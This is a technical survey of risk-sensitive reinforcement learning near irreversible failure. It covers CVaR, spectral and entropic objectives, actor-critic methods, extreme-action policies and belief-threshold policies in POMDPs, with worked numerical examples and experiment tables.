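The CVaR experiment had a safe exit with a reward of 1 and another exit that was better on average but riskier to reach, because the cells around it gave a reward of −2 with probability 0.5. The agent used a single trained network for all risk levels. For each level α, it tried 256 starting stocks and kept the one with the best estimated CVaR. At low α it went to the safe exit, and as α rose it took the risky one more often.

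Some runs ended with a return of zero, which is never optimal on this grid. Ávila Pires and colleagues explain this by ties between actions. If the agent estimates that it will reach its target whatever it does, every action scores 0 and it picks one at random. Each step divides the stock by the discount factor of 0.997, so the target grows. After four wasted steps, a target of 0.99 exceeds 1, the reward at the safe exit. Eventually the stock falls so far below zero that no future return can offset it.

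In theory, the agent should recover at that point, because a CVaR agent that is far enough behind its target maximises its expected return. Inaccurate estimates or episodes that end too soon therefore probably also contribute to the failure, but the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

In a risk-seeking version, the agent maximised the average of its best returns. It could get about 3 for certain or take a path with three rewards that were each 1.5 or 0 with equal probability. When it optimised the best 10% of returns, or a smaller fraction, it aimed for the maximum of about 4.5 and got it in roughly one run in eight. Actions could tie here even with correct estimates, because after a 0 on the first cell the agent could no longer reach its target, so all actions scored 0 and it moved at random. A total return of zero required three rewards of 0 and two random moves further down the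 risky path. The probability of this was 1/8 · 1/4 ≈ 0.03, which matched the observed frequency.

The largest test used Pong, an Atari game in which two players hit a ball back and forth. Ávila Pires and colleagues asked for particular score differences, with later points discounted, in episodes of 25 seconds:

| Requested return | Average return achieved |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2.26 |
| 2 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 0.88 |
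| 0 | −0.23 |
| −1 | −1.03 |
| −2 | −2.06 |
| −4 | −3.97 |

The researchers couldn't reproduce the results in these longer episodes with random starting stocks alone. They also had to replace the stocks in the recorded experience with new random ones and recalculate the stocks that followed, which is possible because the game doesn't depend on the stock. They suspect that the agent missed the target of 4 because its training data contained too few useful examples of such high returns. The Pong experiment shows that the method can work with images as input, but it doesn't test how an agent behaves near irreversible failure.

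### Spectral risk measures in eight dimensions

DηN handles one target at a time, whereas a spectral risk measure may need several. Moghimi and Ku's algorithm, QR-SRM, adds the discounted reward so far and the current discount factor to the state. These two numbers are enough to calculate the distance to every target.

The algorithm alternates between two stages. It first holds the targets fixed and learns a policy by quantile regression. It then takes new targets from the quantiles of the learned return distribution at the starting state. Moghimi and Ku prove that with exact learning, the score never falls from one round to the next, but they don't prove that it reaches the optimum.

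The algorithm can get stuck in the earlier two-reward example, where the choice is between a sure 5 and a gamble. At α = 0.45, always taking the sure 5 gives returns of 5 and 15, so the 45% quantile is 5. With a target of 5, the sure 5 is again the best choice after a first reward of 0, and the target never changes. The CVaR stays at 5, although gambling only after a 0 would give 5.33. A search over all targets would find the better policy, but Moghimi and Ku consider this impractical when there are many targets.

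In their option experiment, the agent holds the right to sell an asset at a fixed price and decides at each step whether to use it. It learns a switching curve, the boundary in price and time between selling and waiting. Agents trained at α = 1, 0.6 and 0.2 learned different curves, and those with a lower α sold sooner. There is no failure state, so the differences come from the objective.

In a ten-step trading task, Moghimi and Ku also calculated the risk level that an agent trained on CVaR at 0.5 was effectively applying to its remaining returns. In one run, this level went from 0.5 to 0.17, then to 0.36 and 0.08, and later up to 0.82. The objective stayed the same, but gains and losses along the way changed how far the agent was from its target.

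The hardest test was Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft with an eight-dimensional state, four actions and random wind. A crash costs 100 points. The averages over five training runs were:

| Algorithm and objective | Mean return | CVaR at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN, mean | 32.7 | −24.8 |
| QR-SRM, mean | 27.4 | −8.1 |
| QR-SRM, CVaR at 0.2 | 22.3 | −13.5 |
| QR-SRM, half mean and half CVaR at 0.2 | 31.7 | −2.9 |

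The agent trained only on CVaR at 0.2 had a worse CVaR at 0.2 than the agent trained on the mixture. Moghimi and Ku attribute this partly to "blindness to success", a known weakness of CVaR training. If two policies crash in their worst fifth of runs, the objective can't distinguish them even if one lands safely in all the others. Putting some weight on the mean makes the objective account for those other runs. However, the CVaR figures varied between training runs with standard deviations of 15 to 23 points, so the ranking is uncertain. Moghimi and Ku also don't report at what height, speed or tilt the lander became more cautious.

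### How far a learned switch can be from the right place

One of the DηN experiments comes close to measuring this directly. The agent had to leave a grid quickly without losing more than a set amount of reward. The short route took three steps and lost about 5.98, while a free route took five steps. An optimal agent therefore switches to the short route once the allowed loss reaches 5.98. Each unit of loss beyond the limit incurred a penalty of 50 in one version and 500 in another, which should make little difference to an optimal agent. The average numbers of steps were:

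| Allowed loss | Optimal | Learned, penalty 50 | Learned, penalty 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5.87 | 12.07 |
| 2 | 5 | 5.37 | 6.77 |
| 6 | 3 | 4.93 | 6.50 |
| 7 | 3 | 3.40 | 5.97 |

With the smaller penalty, the agent still usually took the free route at an allowed loss of 6 and mostly took the short one at 7, so it switched too late. With the larger penalty, it rarely switched even at 7. Ávila Pires and colleagues suspect that small errors in the estimated returns caused this, and a rough calculation supports that explanation. The short route saves two steps, an advantage that disappears if the agent overestimates the excess loss by 0.04 at a penalty of 50, or by 0.004 at a penalty of 500.

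The switch in this experiment depends on an allowance that the researchers set, and there is no ruinous state. The experiment still shows that a heavier penalty can move a learned switch when it shouldn't, because the penalty also multiplies the errors.

### Smooth fits to values with kinks and jumps

Near failure, the value function often has sharp features that a network may smooth out. At the switching point in Chen's growth example, the slope changes abruptly and the value of gambling jumps.

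As a rough approximation of a smooth fit, suppose the agent replaces each action's value with its average over that state and the five states on either side. At state 30, gambling is worse than playing safe by about 41, but just above it, gambling is better by less than 2. Any average that includes state 30 therefore favours playing safe, so the agent is too cautious and plays safe up to state 35 instead of 30. In the decline example, the same averaging makes the agent too reckless, extending the gambling zone from state 16 to state 19. A trained network could err differently, because its errors also affect the targets it learns from.

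*Reinforcement Learning for optimal dividend problem under diffusion model* (2023) describes a learned policy without a sharp switch. A company with a single reserve pays varied, cautious dividends near ruin and increasingly prefers immediate payment as its reserve grows. The change is gradual partly because the method learns a probability distribution over payments instead of one best payment. The method also uses a separate network for the slope of the value function, partly because a slope calculated from an approximate value function may be unreliable near ruin.

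Value functions can be much more irregular than Chen's. *The Gambler's Problem and Beyond* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020) analyses a gambler who bets any part of their money at unfavourable odds until they reach a target or run out. If the chance of winning each bet is 0.4, the chance of reaching the target is 0.4 from halfway, 0.16 from a quarter of the way and 0.64 from three quarters. Repeating this halving produces a fractal, a curve in which every small section is a scaled copy of the whole. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, although it rises from 0 to 1.

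No neural network of fixed size can reproduce this curve exactly. Wang, Li and colleagues also prove that dividing the range into N bins leaves an average error that shrinks no faster than 1/N. A network could still choose well, because one optimal policy is to bet everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less, and other bets are often equally good. A complicated value function can thus have a simple optimal policy, which is a reason to consider learning the policy or the boundary directly.

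A more troubling problem is that the Bellman equation has false solutions when there is no discounting. In these solutions, every state between ruin and the target has the same value, which can be any constant of 1 or more. A network can fit a constant more easily than a fractal, so Q-learning could converge to one of these solutions and show almost no error. Its values would then not show how close a state is to ruin. With discounting, the true value function is the only solution.

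### Rare failures and missing information

Quantile regression can miss rare failures entirely. Suppose a machine earns a reward of 1 per step but has a 0.5% chance at each step of breaking down, which gives −100 and ends the process. With a discount factor of 0.99, running it is worth about 33. Leaving it idle earns 0.5 per step and is worth 50, so a risk-neutral agent should leave it idle.

With 50 quantiles, the default in Moghimi and Ku's code, the lowest one estimates the 1% point of the distribution. A breakdown at the next step takes up the lowest 0.5%, below that point, so no estimate includes it. This happens at every step, and under the plain quantile loss the value of running the machine settles at 100, as if it could never break down. The agent would therefore run the machine, even though it has a 63% chance of breaking down within 200 steps. Tabular Q-learning averages over all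 outcomes, so it wouldn't have this problem.

Using more than 100 quantiles would reveal the breakdown in this example, but it slows learning. In QR-SRM, the number of operations needed to choose an action grows with the square of the number of quantiles, so going from 50 to 200 quantiles takes about 16 times as many operations.

More quantiles can't make up for missing experience. An agent that seldom comes near failure has few samples there, so its network must generalise from safer states. This probably matters more in high dimensions, because the agent may have visited one part of the switching surface often and another part never.

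The inputs must also distinguish between states that carry different risks. If the agent with two reserves observed only their total, it couldn't tell reserves of 50 and 50 from reserves of 95 and 5, although only the second pair is within one loss of failure. It therefore couldn't learn the L-shaped boundary, however long it trained.

Researchers who study a trained agent can make a similar mistake. Suppose an agent has ten reserves and plays safe exactly when at least one is at 30 or below. If researchers plotted its choices against one reserve, with all states equally common, they would see it play safe every time that reserve was at 30 or below. They would also see it play safe 24% of the time when that reserve was above 30, because at least one of the other nine would be at 30 or below. The agent would look inconsistent, but a plot against its smallest reserve would show that it always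 switches at 30.

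## What happens when actions are continuous?

Chen's agent and the coin player choose between two fixed actions. An agent that chooses an amount, like the can-collecting robot setting its speed, might change its behaviour gradually, with no switching point. Mathematicians solved the simplest case, choosing how much to bet, decades ago.

### How much to stake

Wang, Li and colleagues' gambler chooses such an amount, betting until reaching a target or running out of money. Suppose the gambler stakes a whole number of dollars in each round and wins with probability p. Dubins and Savage proved that if p is at most 0.5, it is optimal to stake everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less, a strategy they called bold play. If p is at least 0.5, it is optimal to stake 1 dollar every time. Ekhad and Zeilberger (2014), in *How to Gamble If You're in a Hurry*, credit Dubins and Savage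 with both results, while Schweinsberg, in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, credits the second to Ross.

Suppose the gambler has 100 dollars and wants 200. With a constant stake of k dollars, both ruin and the target are n = 100/k stakes away, and the chance of success is 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^n):

| Stake | Success at p = 0.6 | Success at p = 0.4 | Average number of rounds |
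|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (bold play) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 3.8 |
| 25 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 13 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 48 |
| 1 | All but 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 500 |

These numbers follow from the total amount staked. At p = 0.4, each dollar staked loses 20 cents on average, so the expected final wealth is 100 minus 0.2 times the expected total of all stakes. The final wealth is either 0 or 200, so dividing by 200 gives the chance of success, which is 0.5 minus 0.001 times that total. Bold play stakes 100 dollars in all, and unit bets stake about 500. At p = 0.6, the chance of success is 0.5 plus 0.001 times the expected total, so the gambler should stake as much in total as possible before the game ends.

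The proof for favourable odds checks whether a single larger stake could ever help. Let f(x) be the chance of success from x dollars with unit stakes, and let q = 1 − p. Staking y dollars once and then returning to unit stakes gives p·f(x + y) + q·f(x − y). Virtual Laboratories' *Red and Black*, a set of online probability exercises, reduces the claim that this never exceeds f(x) to

pq·(p^y − q^y)·(p^(y−1) − q^(y−1)) ≥ 0

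When p is larger than q, neither bracket can be negative, so no stake beats 1 dollar.

The gambler plays cautiously when the odds are good and recklessly when they are bad, as Chen's agent does near failure. Both are risk-neutral, and the gambler maximises the expected value of a reward that is 1 at the target and 0 at ruin. Far from failure, immediate rewards outweigh the danger for Chen's agent, so it plays recklessly when the odds are good and cautiously when they are bad. The gambler has no immediate rewards and follows the same rule from 1 dollar to 199. Under bold play, the stake rises steadily until the gambler is halfway to the target and then falls steadily, without a jump.

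A deadline makes large stakes optimal again, even at favourable odds. With one round left and p = 0.6, the gambler has to stake all 100 dollars to reach 200. With three rounds left, the best first stake is 50 dollars, and the chance of success is 0.648, the probability of winning at least two of the three rounds. A gambler with more time can use intermediate stakes. Ekhad and Zeilberger calculate that staking about a tenth of current wealth each round reaches 200 dollars with probability 0.9999 in about 45 rounds, compared with 500 for unit bets.

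The tiny remaining chance of ruin comes from the minimum stake. *Timid Play is Optimal When the Trials are Favorable* points out that a gambler who could make arbitrarily small bets at favourable odds would reach the target with probability 1. A continuous action can therefore remove a danger that a fixed gamble creates. In Chen's growth example, an agent at state 15 has to play safe for a gain of 1, because it could lose 30 on the full gamble. If it could scale the gamble down so that it could lose at most 14, it would gain about 2.4 on average and could not fail on that step. The best stake would then probably grow with the reserve instead of jumping at state 31.

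An upper limit on the stake can also change the best strategy. In *Subfair red-and-black with a limit*, Heath, Pruitt and Sudderth (1972) studied casinos that offer unfavourable odds and cap each bet. Betting as boldly as the cap allows is still optimal if the cap is a half, a third, a quarter and so on of the target. If the cap is between a quarter and a third of the target, for example, bold play is not necessarily optimal.

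### From a maximum to an actor and a critic

The gambler can find the maximum in the Bellman equation by comparing all possible stakes, but a machine with many motors has too many actions for that. A simulated dog that researchers often use as a test has 38 action dimensions. Even if each could take only two values, there would be about 275 billion combinations to compare at every step.

Actor-critic methods avoid the comparison by training two networks. The critic estimates Q(s, a), and the actor outputs an action μ(s). If θ stands for the actor's weights, the update moves them in the direction

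∇_θ μ(s) · ∇_a Q(s, a), evaluated at a = μ(s)

The first factor is the effect of each weight on the action, and the second is the slope of the critic's estimate as the action changes. The update therefore shifts the action in the direction that increases the critic's estimate near the current action, without evaluating the rest of the range. Other methods use a stochastic actor, π(a|s), which outputs a probability distribution over actions, usually a bell-shaped Gaussian whose mean and spread the network sets.

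### A policy gradient for the entropic objective

To make an actor risk-sensitive, a designer needs to know how its weights affect the risk-sensitive objective. For the entropic measure the derivation is short. Write β for −λ, so that a negative β means aversion to risk. The objective is

J(θ) = (1/β)·ln E[e^(βG)]

The probability of a run is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Only the action probabilities depend on θ, so the gradient of the logarithm of a run's probability is

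g = Σ ∇_θ ln π(a_t|s_t)

where the sum runs over the steps t. For any probability P, ∇P = P·∇ln P, so the gradient of E[e^(βG)] is E[e^(βG)·g]. Differentiating the logarithm in J then gives

∇J = (1/β)·E[ e^(βG) / E[e^(βG)] · g ]

Each run is weighted in proportion to its exponentiated return. For a risk-averse agent, 1/β is negative, so the update lowers the probability of the actions in every sampled run, most strongly in the worst runs. As β approaches 0, the formula becomes the ordinary policy gradient, E[G·g].

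These weights make the estimate noisy. Suppose an agent gets a return of 100 in 99% of runs and fails with a return of 0 in the rest. At β = −0.1, a successful run has weight e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.000045 and a failed run has weight 1, so failures supply 99.6% of the total weight. But a batch of 100 runs has a 37% chance of containing no failures, in which case the estimate leaves out the runs that largely determine the objective.

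*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (Noorani, Mavridis and Baras, 2022) presents two algorithms based on this objective. One weights actions by exponentiated returns from complete runs, and the other, R-AC, trains a critic to estimate the exponentiated return directly. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the complete-run method learned faster than its risk-neutral counterpart and performed better on poles of other lengths. The actor in these experiments had one hidden layer of 16 units.

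Exponentiated returns are hard for a network to represent. If balancing the pole in CartPole earns 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, a good state has a value of almost 100. At β = 1, the critic would have to output about e¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 × 10⁴³, but the largest 32-bit floating-point number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. At β = −1, the correct output is so close to zero that the critic can hardly separate good states from slightly worse ones. In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, Granados and Pacheco (2026) trained such a critic on CartPole with β at −1, −0.1, 0.1 and 1, and it led to an optimal policy at only one of these settings. The problem can also occur without a network. On a 10 by 10 grid with a cliff, their tabular learner's values exploded at β = −10, and it never found a path to the goal.

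### The Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic

Granados and Pacheco start by replacing the gradient over complete runs with one that needs only single steps. In the ordinary policy gradient, rewards from before an action drop out because the action can't change them. Here they multiply the run's weight, so they remain as a weight on states. For a deterministic actor, the result is

∇J = Σ ρ*(s) · ∇_θ μ(s) · ∇_a Q^β(s, a)

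where the sum runs over states (an integral if they are continuous) and Q^β is the entropic counterpart of the Q-value. The weights ρ*(s) count visits to each state after giving more weight to bad runs, or to good runs if β is positive. Apart from ρ*, the formula matches the usual actor update, and no exponential appears outside Q^β.

Their algorithm, rsEAC, builds on TD3, a standard actor-critic method, and works as follows:

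1. The actor acts with some random noise. The algorithm stores each transition in memory and later draws random batches from it.
2. The critic outputs L(s, a), the logarithm of the exponentiated return, so that L/β estimates Q^β and the network never has to produce a huge number.
3. For each transition, the algorithm compares the estimate x = L(s, a) with the target y = βr + γ·L(s′, a′). It trains two critics and uses the one that gives the lower value for the next state.
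4. The squared error (e^x − e^y)² has a gradient proportional to e^x·(e^x − e^y). The algorithm rewrites this as e^m·f, where m = x + max(x, y) and f always lies between −1 and 1, so only e^m can overflow.
5. The algorithm subtracts the same number from every m in the batch, the largest m if β is positive and the smallest if β is negative. It then clips the results to between −5 and 5.
6. On every second step, the actor moves its action in the direction that increases L/β.

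The last step uses states from memory without weighting them by ρ*, and it omits a term that is hard to estimate. Granados and Pacheco prove that small enough updates of this kind still improve a policy that has separate parameters for every state, which a network does not have. With the stabilised critic, the agent learned an optimal CartPole policy at all four values of β.

The main tests used Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Ant, three robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The robots earned reward for speed in either direction, but on one side the reward included random noise with a mean of zero. Its standard deviation was 10 for Swimmer and HalfCheetah and 7 for Ant. Each robot could observe its position, so it could avoid the noisy side by moving the other way.

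Granados and Pacheco compared rsEAC with R-AC and two other risk-averse algorithms over ten training runs of a million steps each. They chose β for each task from −0.05, −0.01 and −0.0025. The rsEAC agents spent little time on the noisy side and outperformed R-AC on every task. Their returns were similar to those of mean-variance policy iteration, which penalises variation in the reward at each step, except on Ant, where rsEAC did better.

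These tasks show that the algorithm can learn to avoid noise when actions are continuous, but the risk in them is much simpler than the movement. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the entropic measure subtracts exactly |β|σ²/2 from the mean. In Swimmer, each step on the noisy side is therefore equivalent to a fixed penalty of 2.5 at β = −0.05 or 0.125 at β = −0.0025. The noise does no irreversible damage to any robot, so the robots learn to avoid it only because of the objective, and the designers chose where the noisy region begins.

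The clipping in step 5 may also weaken caution when disasters are rare and large. Suppose β = −0.05 and an action has a 1% chance of an outcome worth 400 less than the usual one. The entropic measure values this action at about 308 below the usual outcome. If every batch also contains a transition from a state as good as the usual outcome, the clipped updates balance at only about 12 below it, not far from the risk-neutral value of 4 below. Clipping stabilizes training by limiting the influence of extreme outcomes, but a risk-averse agent should give those outcomes the most weight. Granados and Pacheco acknowledge that some instability may remain and that β needs tuning for each task.

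An earlier method avoids exponentials by ranking episodes. Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues, in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (2023), collected 30 complete episodes at a time, sorted them by total reward and weighted each only by its position in the cumulative distribution, regardless of how low its reward was. Under their pessimistic setting, an episode at the 10th percentile counts about 3.6 times as much as one at the 90th.

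Markowitz and colleagues tested the method on six tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulations in which robots move among obstacles. Two kinds of robot each had to reach goals, press buttons and push boxes. The pessimistic agents had fewer accidents than the risk-neutral ones and also collected more total reward, which would not happen if they were only trading reward for safety. They attribute the result to better exploration and a continuing focus on situations that the agent handles badly. Part of the improvement therefore came from more effective learning, so we can't tell from the safer behaviour alone how much the agent's preferences contributed.

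### When the best amount is an extreme

A continuous range of actions doesn't guarantee gradual behaviour. In bang-bang control, the best policy uses only the ends of the range, such as full thrust forwards and full thrust backwards. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, explain when this happens in systems where the action has a linear effect on the rate at which the state changes. Let k be the gain in future value per unit of action, and let the action a range from −1 to 1. The best action then depends on its cost:

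| Cost of the action | Quantity to maximise | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| None | k·a | 1 if k is positive, −1 if k is negative |
| The size of a | k·a − size of a | 0 if k is between −1 and 1, otherwise 1 or −1 |
| a² | k·a − a² | k/2, or the nearest limit if k/2 is out of range |

With no cost, the best action jumps when k changes sign. With a quadratic cost, it changes smoothly.

A risk penalty can have the same effect as a quadratic cost. Suppose an agent scales a gamble by a factor a between 0 and 1, and nothing can fail. The full gamble has a Gaussian payoff with mean 1 and standard deviation 10. A risk-neutral agent always chooses a = 1. Under the entropic measure with λ = 0.02, the agent maximises a − a², so it chooses a = 0.5, and this fraction shrinks smoothly as λ rises.

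Limited liability has the opposite effect. Suppose the coin player can put a fraction a into the risky coin and the rest into the safe one, so that a win pays 1 + 9a and a loss pays 1 − 11a. If the player has 8 dollars in the last round, the recorded loss is capped at 8. Fractions of 0 and 1 are then each worth 1 dollar on average, an even split is worth 0.50, and the worst fraction, about 0.82, is worth 0.18. The best fraction is 1 below 8 dollars and 0 above. The switch is as sharp as it was with two actions because intermediate fractions keep part of the risk without making full use of the cap on losses.

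Trained agents often use extreme actions too. Seyde and colleagues replaced the usual Gaussian policy in four deep reinforcement learning algorithms with one that could choose only the minimum or maximum in each action dimension. On most of the simulated robots, the restricted agents did about as well as the originals. The Gaussian agents had also drifted towards the extremes, especially on the walking robots. When swinging up and balancing a pole, they used extreme actions for the swing and very small ones for balancing.

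Extreme actions may also result from the training method. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, trained a simulated pair of legs with 80 muscles to walk. The policy sampled muscle commands from an unbounded Gaussian, and the simulator clipped them to the allowed range. About 89% of the commands were within 5% of a limit. Random sampling was not the main cause, because 84% would still have been there if the policy had always used its mean action.

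He, Zhou and colleagues then replaced the clipping with a smooth squashing function and compared three versions with the same body, task and reward. The versions differed only in the entropy bonus, a reward for randomness that keeps the agent exploring. With the bonus calculated before squashing, 71% of commands were near a limit, compared with 30% without a bonus and 19% with the bonus calculated after squashing. A bonus calculated before squashing rewards a wider spread but doesn't keep the mean away from the limits, whereas one calculated afterwards pulls the mean inwards.

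*Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an even larger difference. On one maze task with a humanoid robot, 0.7% of action components were close to a limit under one training method and 92% under another. Researchers who see a trained agent alternate between extremes therefore can't conclude that the task has a switching point there.

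A smooth learned policy also doesn't prove that the best policy is smooth. In *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC*, Shamass (2026) used a task in which a cart must reach the centre of a track and nearly stop there as quickly as possible. The best strategy is full thrust in one direction, then a single switch to full thrust in the other. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm with an entropy bonus, learned a much softer switch, with only 32% of its actions close to full thrust. It was still only slightly slower, taking 31.6 steps on average compared with 30.3 for the best strategy.

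Shamass then added a training term that pushed the actor towards the action limits. The share of near-maximal actions rose to 99%, but the cart reached its goal in only 2% of attempts because the agent used full thrust without reversing it at the right moment. For a safety researcher too, where the policy switches between extreme actions matters more than how often it takes them.

### Two good actions and a single peak

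Near a switching point, two very different actions can be almost equally good, with worse ones between them. An actor that only moves uphill may settle on the wrong side. For example, the coin player's actor for the last round might start with an even split at every budget and have a perfect critic. At a budget of b dollars, the worst fraction is (b + 1)/11. This is below 0.5 with 4 dollars or less, so the actor moves up to the full gamble, and above 0.5 with 5 dollars or more, so it moves down to the safe coin. The learned switching point is therefore between 4 and 5 dollars instead of at 8. With 5 dollars, the agent earns 1 dollar on average instead of 2.50.

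This calculation assumes that the actor can choose its action separately at each budget. A neural network tends to give similar outputs for similar states, so near the budget where the best action switches, it may choose intermediate fractions that perform poorly.

A Gaussian policy is also limited by having only one peak. If a car can pass an obstacle on either side, a Gaussian that covers both routes is centred on the obstacle. He, Neumann and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Revisiting Mixture Policies in Entropy-Regularized Actor-Critic* with a one-step problem whose reward has two peaks. Over a range of strong entropy bonuses, the best Gaussian policy sits between the peaks, while a mixture of two Gaussians covers both and earns more. With a weak bonus, the single Gaussian gains less from spreading out and can settle on one peak.

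An agent can also get stuck in the middle while learning. *Decentralized Diffusion Policy Learning for Enhanced Exploration in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Balim and Li, 2026) gives an example in which any real number is a possible action. The immediate reward is 0 at action 0, falls on either side and then rises to narrow peaks of about 0.2 at −0.5 and 0.5. Actions near −0.5 also have a 0.5% chance of leading to a reward of 20,000. The Gaussian policy starts centred at 0, and the peaks are too narrow to shift it. Each update then narrows the policy, so the agent tries the better actions less often. Under the assumptions of the paper's theorem, the agent has at most a 45% chance of ever finding the large reward. In the paper's experiment, a policy without the Gaussian restriction developed two peaks and found the large reward.

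Averaging also occurs when an agent learns from recorded decisions. *DRIVE* (2026) examines automated bidding for advertisements with a policy that predicts the average of the bids in its data. In 17.6% of states, the estimated values had more than one peak. In those states, the policy's bid fell outside the best fifth of possible bids 54.7% of the time, compared with 38.2% in states with one peak. The gap is consistent with harmful averaging, although states with several peaks may also be harder for other reasons.

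One remedy is to choose the kind of action separately from the amount. In *Categorical Policies*, Islam and Huber (2025) have the network first pick one of several modes and then choose a continuous action within it. On a set of simulated robots, their agents learned faster and performed better than Gaussian ones. A study by He, Neumann and colleagues found a smaller benefit from mixtures. Across more than 60 standard tasks, mixtures mostly matched single Gaussians, with clearer gains when there were no intermediate rewards to guide learning. Tasks where success or failure is rare often lack these rewards, so a single Gaussian may be a worse choice near irreversible failure than the standard tasks suggest.

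## What happens when the agent cannot see how close it is to failure?

An agent can adjust its risk-taking to its reserve only if it has information about how large that reserve is. A drone with a faulty battery gauge must act without this information, as must an insulin pump with no record of when the patient last ate.

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) describes such problems. The state changes as in an ordinary Markov decision process, but the agent sees only an observation z, which has probability O(z | s) in state s. After action a and observation z, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one:

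b′(s′) = O(z | s′) · Σ P(s′ | s, a)·b(s) / N

where the sum runs over the possible current states s, and N rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the can-collecting robot starts with a high charge and searches, after which its charge is equally likely to be high or low. If its gauge is right 80% of the time and shows a low charge, the probability that the charge is low is 0.5·0.8 / (0.5·0.8 + 0.5·0.2) = 0.8. If the gauge works perfectly from the next step on, the earlier switching point of about 0.71 applies, and the robot recharges because 0.8 is above it. With a gauge that is right only 70% of the time, the probability of a low charge is at most 0.70, so the robot keeps searching whatever the gauge shows.

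### Equal estimates, different actions

Suppose two agents both estimate their reserve at 35 units, and a loss is fatal if the true reserve is below 30. Compared with playing safe, gambling is 4 better on average if the agent could survive a loss and 36 worse on average if a loss would be fatal. If p is the probability that the reserve is below 30, gambling's average advantage is 4·(1 − p) − 36p = 4 − 40p, which is positive only if p is below 10%.

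The errors in the estimates follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 2 for one agent and 10 for the other. The table adds two further cases for comparison:

| Standard deviation | Chance of being below 30 | Expected gain from gambling | Estimate above which gambling pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.0 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 0.6% | 3.8 | 32.6 |
| 5 | 16% | −2.3 | 36.4 |
| 10 | 31% | −8.3 | 42.8 |

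The agent with the precise estimate should gamble and the other should play safe. In general, an agent should gamble if its estimate exceeds 30 by at least 1.28 standard deviations. The switching point at 30 has become a line in the plane of estimate and uncertainty. An agent can cross that line just because its information improves, even if its reserve stays the same.

This makes the switch hard to recognise from outside, because the agent's sharp rule produces behaviour that looks gradual when plotted against the true reserve. Suppose the agent whose readings have a standard deviation of 10 relies on a single reading and gambles whenever it is above 42.8. An observer who knows the true reserve would see the agent gamble 10% of the time at a reserve of 30, half the time at 43 and 90% of the time at 56.

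Uncertainty can sometimes favor gambling over caution. If a fatal loss carried a penalty of only 2, as it might with limited liability, gambling would be the better choice up to a 67% chance of ruin. At an estimate of 28, the precise agent has an 84% chance of being below 30 and should play safe, while the imprecise one has a 58% chance and should gamble.

### When it pays to check first

This rule covers only one step and leaves out the value of gathering information. If the agents could take an exact reading before choosing, the imprecise agent would gamble in the 69% of cases where a loss is survivable, raising its expected gain from 0 to 2.77. The precise agent would avoid only a 0.6% chance of ruin, which is worth 0.22 to it.

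If a reading costs 1, the best choice depends on p as follows:

| Chance of being below 30 | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 2.8% | Gamble at once |
| 2.8% to 75% | Take a reading first |
| Above 75% | Play safe at once |

Two other switching points now replace the single one at 10%. An agent that seems to hesitate near failure may therefore value checking more than acting, without being either cautious or reckless.

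### When is a threshold in the belief optimal?

In this example, one probability describes everything that matters about the belief. With M possible states, a belief consists of M − 1 independent numbers, and the beliefs at which the agent switches actions form a surface. Several theorems describe the shape of that surface, mostly for risk-neutral agents.

The most general result concerns problems in which the agent either stops or continues. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) shows that the beliefs at which stopping is best form a convex set, so if stopping is best at two beliefs, it is also best at every mixture of them. This holds because the value of stopping is an average over states and therefore varies linearly between the two beliefs. The best achievable value is never less than the value of stopping. It is also convex and equals the value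 of stopping at both beliefs, so it can't be greater anywhere between them. In the example above, gambling and playing safe both end the search for information, and each is best over a single interval.

A stronger result would be that the agent always becomes bolder as its belief improves, but that requires a way to rank beliefs. The usual choice is the monotone likelihood ratio order, in which one belief ranks above another if the ratio of its probability to the other's never falls as the state rises. Many pairs of beliefs cannot be ranked this way. This is true of the two agents that estimate their reserve at 35, because the imprecise agent gives more probability to both very low and very high reserves. A theorem based on this order therefore doesn't determine which of them should be more cautious.

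*Multiple Stopping Time POMDPs* (2017) partly avoids this difficulty by comparing beliefs only along certain straight lines, where any two beliefs on the same line can be ranked. Under the paper's conditions, the policy switches at most once along each line, and the switching points form a curve that divides the belief space into two connected regions.

In *Optimal Threshold Type Policies for Partially Observable Restless Bandits*, Krishna, Meshram and Kaza (2026) study a controller that monitors wildlife at many locations but can switch on only a few sensors at a time. A sensor reveals the state of its location when it is on and nothing when it is off. They analyse each location separately, replacing the shared limit with a reward for leaving that location's sensor off. They ask whether the controller should switch the sensor on once its belief points to enough animal activity.

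A better belief always has a higher value, but that doesn't guarantee that a threshold policy is optimal. A better belief raises the value of what follows whether the sensor is on or off, and the difference between the two can rise or fall. In the reserve example, the agent's prospects improve steadily as p falls, but a reading is worth taking only in the middle range. Krishna and colleagues solve this by limiting how fast the value can change with the belief. If the immediate advantage of switching the sensor on grows fast enough from each state to the next, it outweighs any opposing change in future value, and a threshold policy is optimal.

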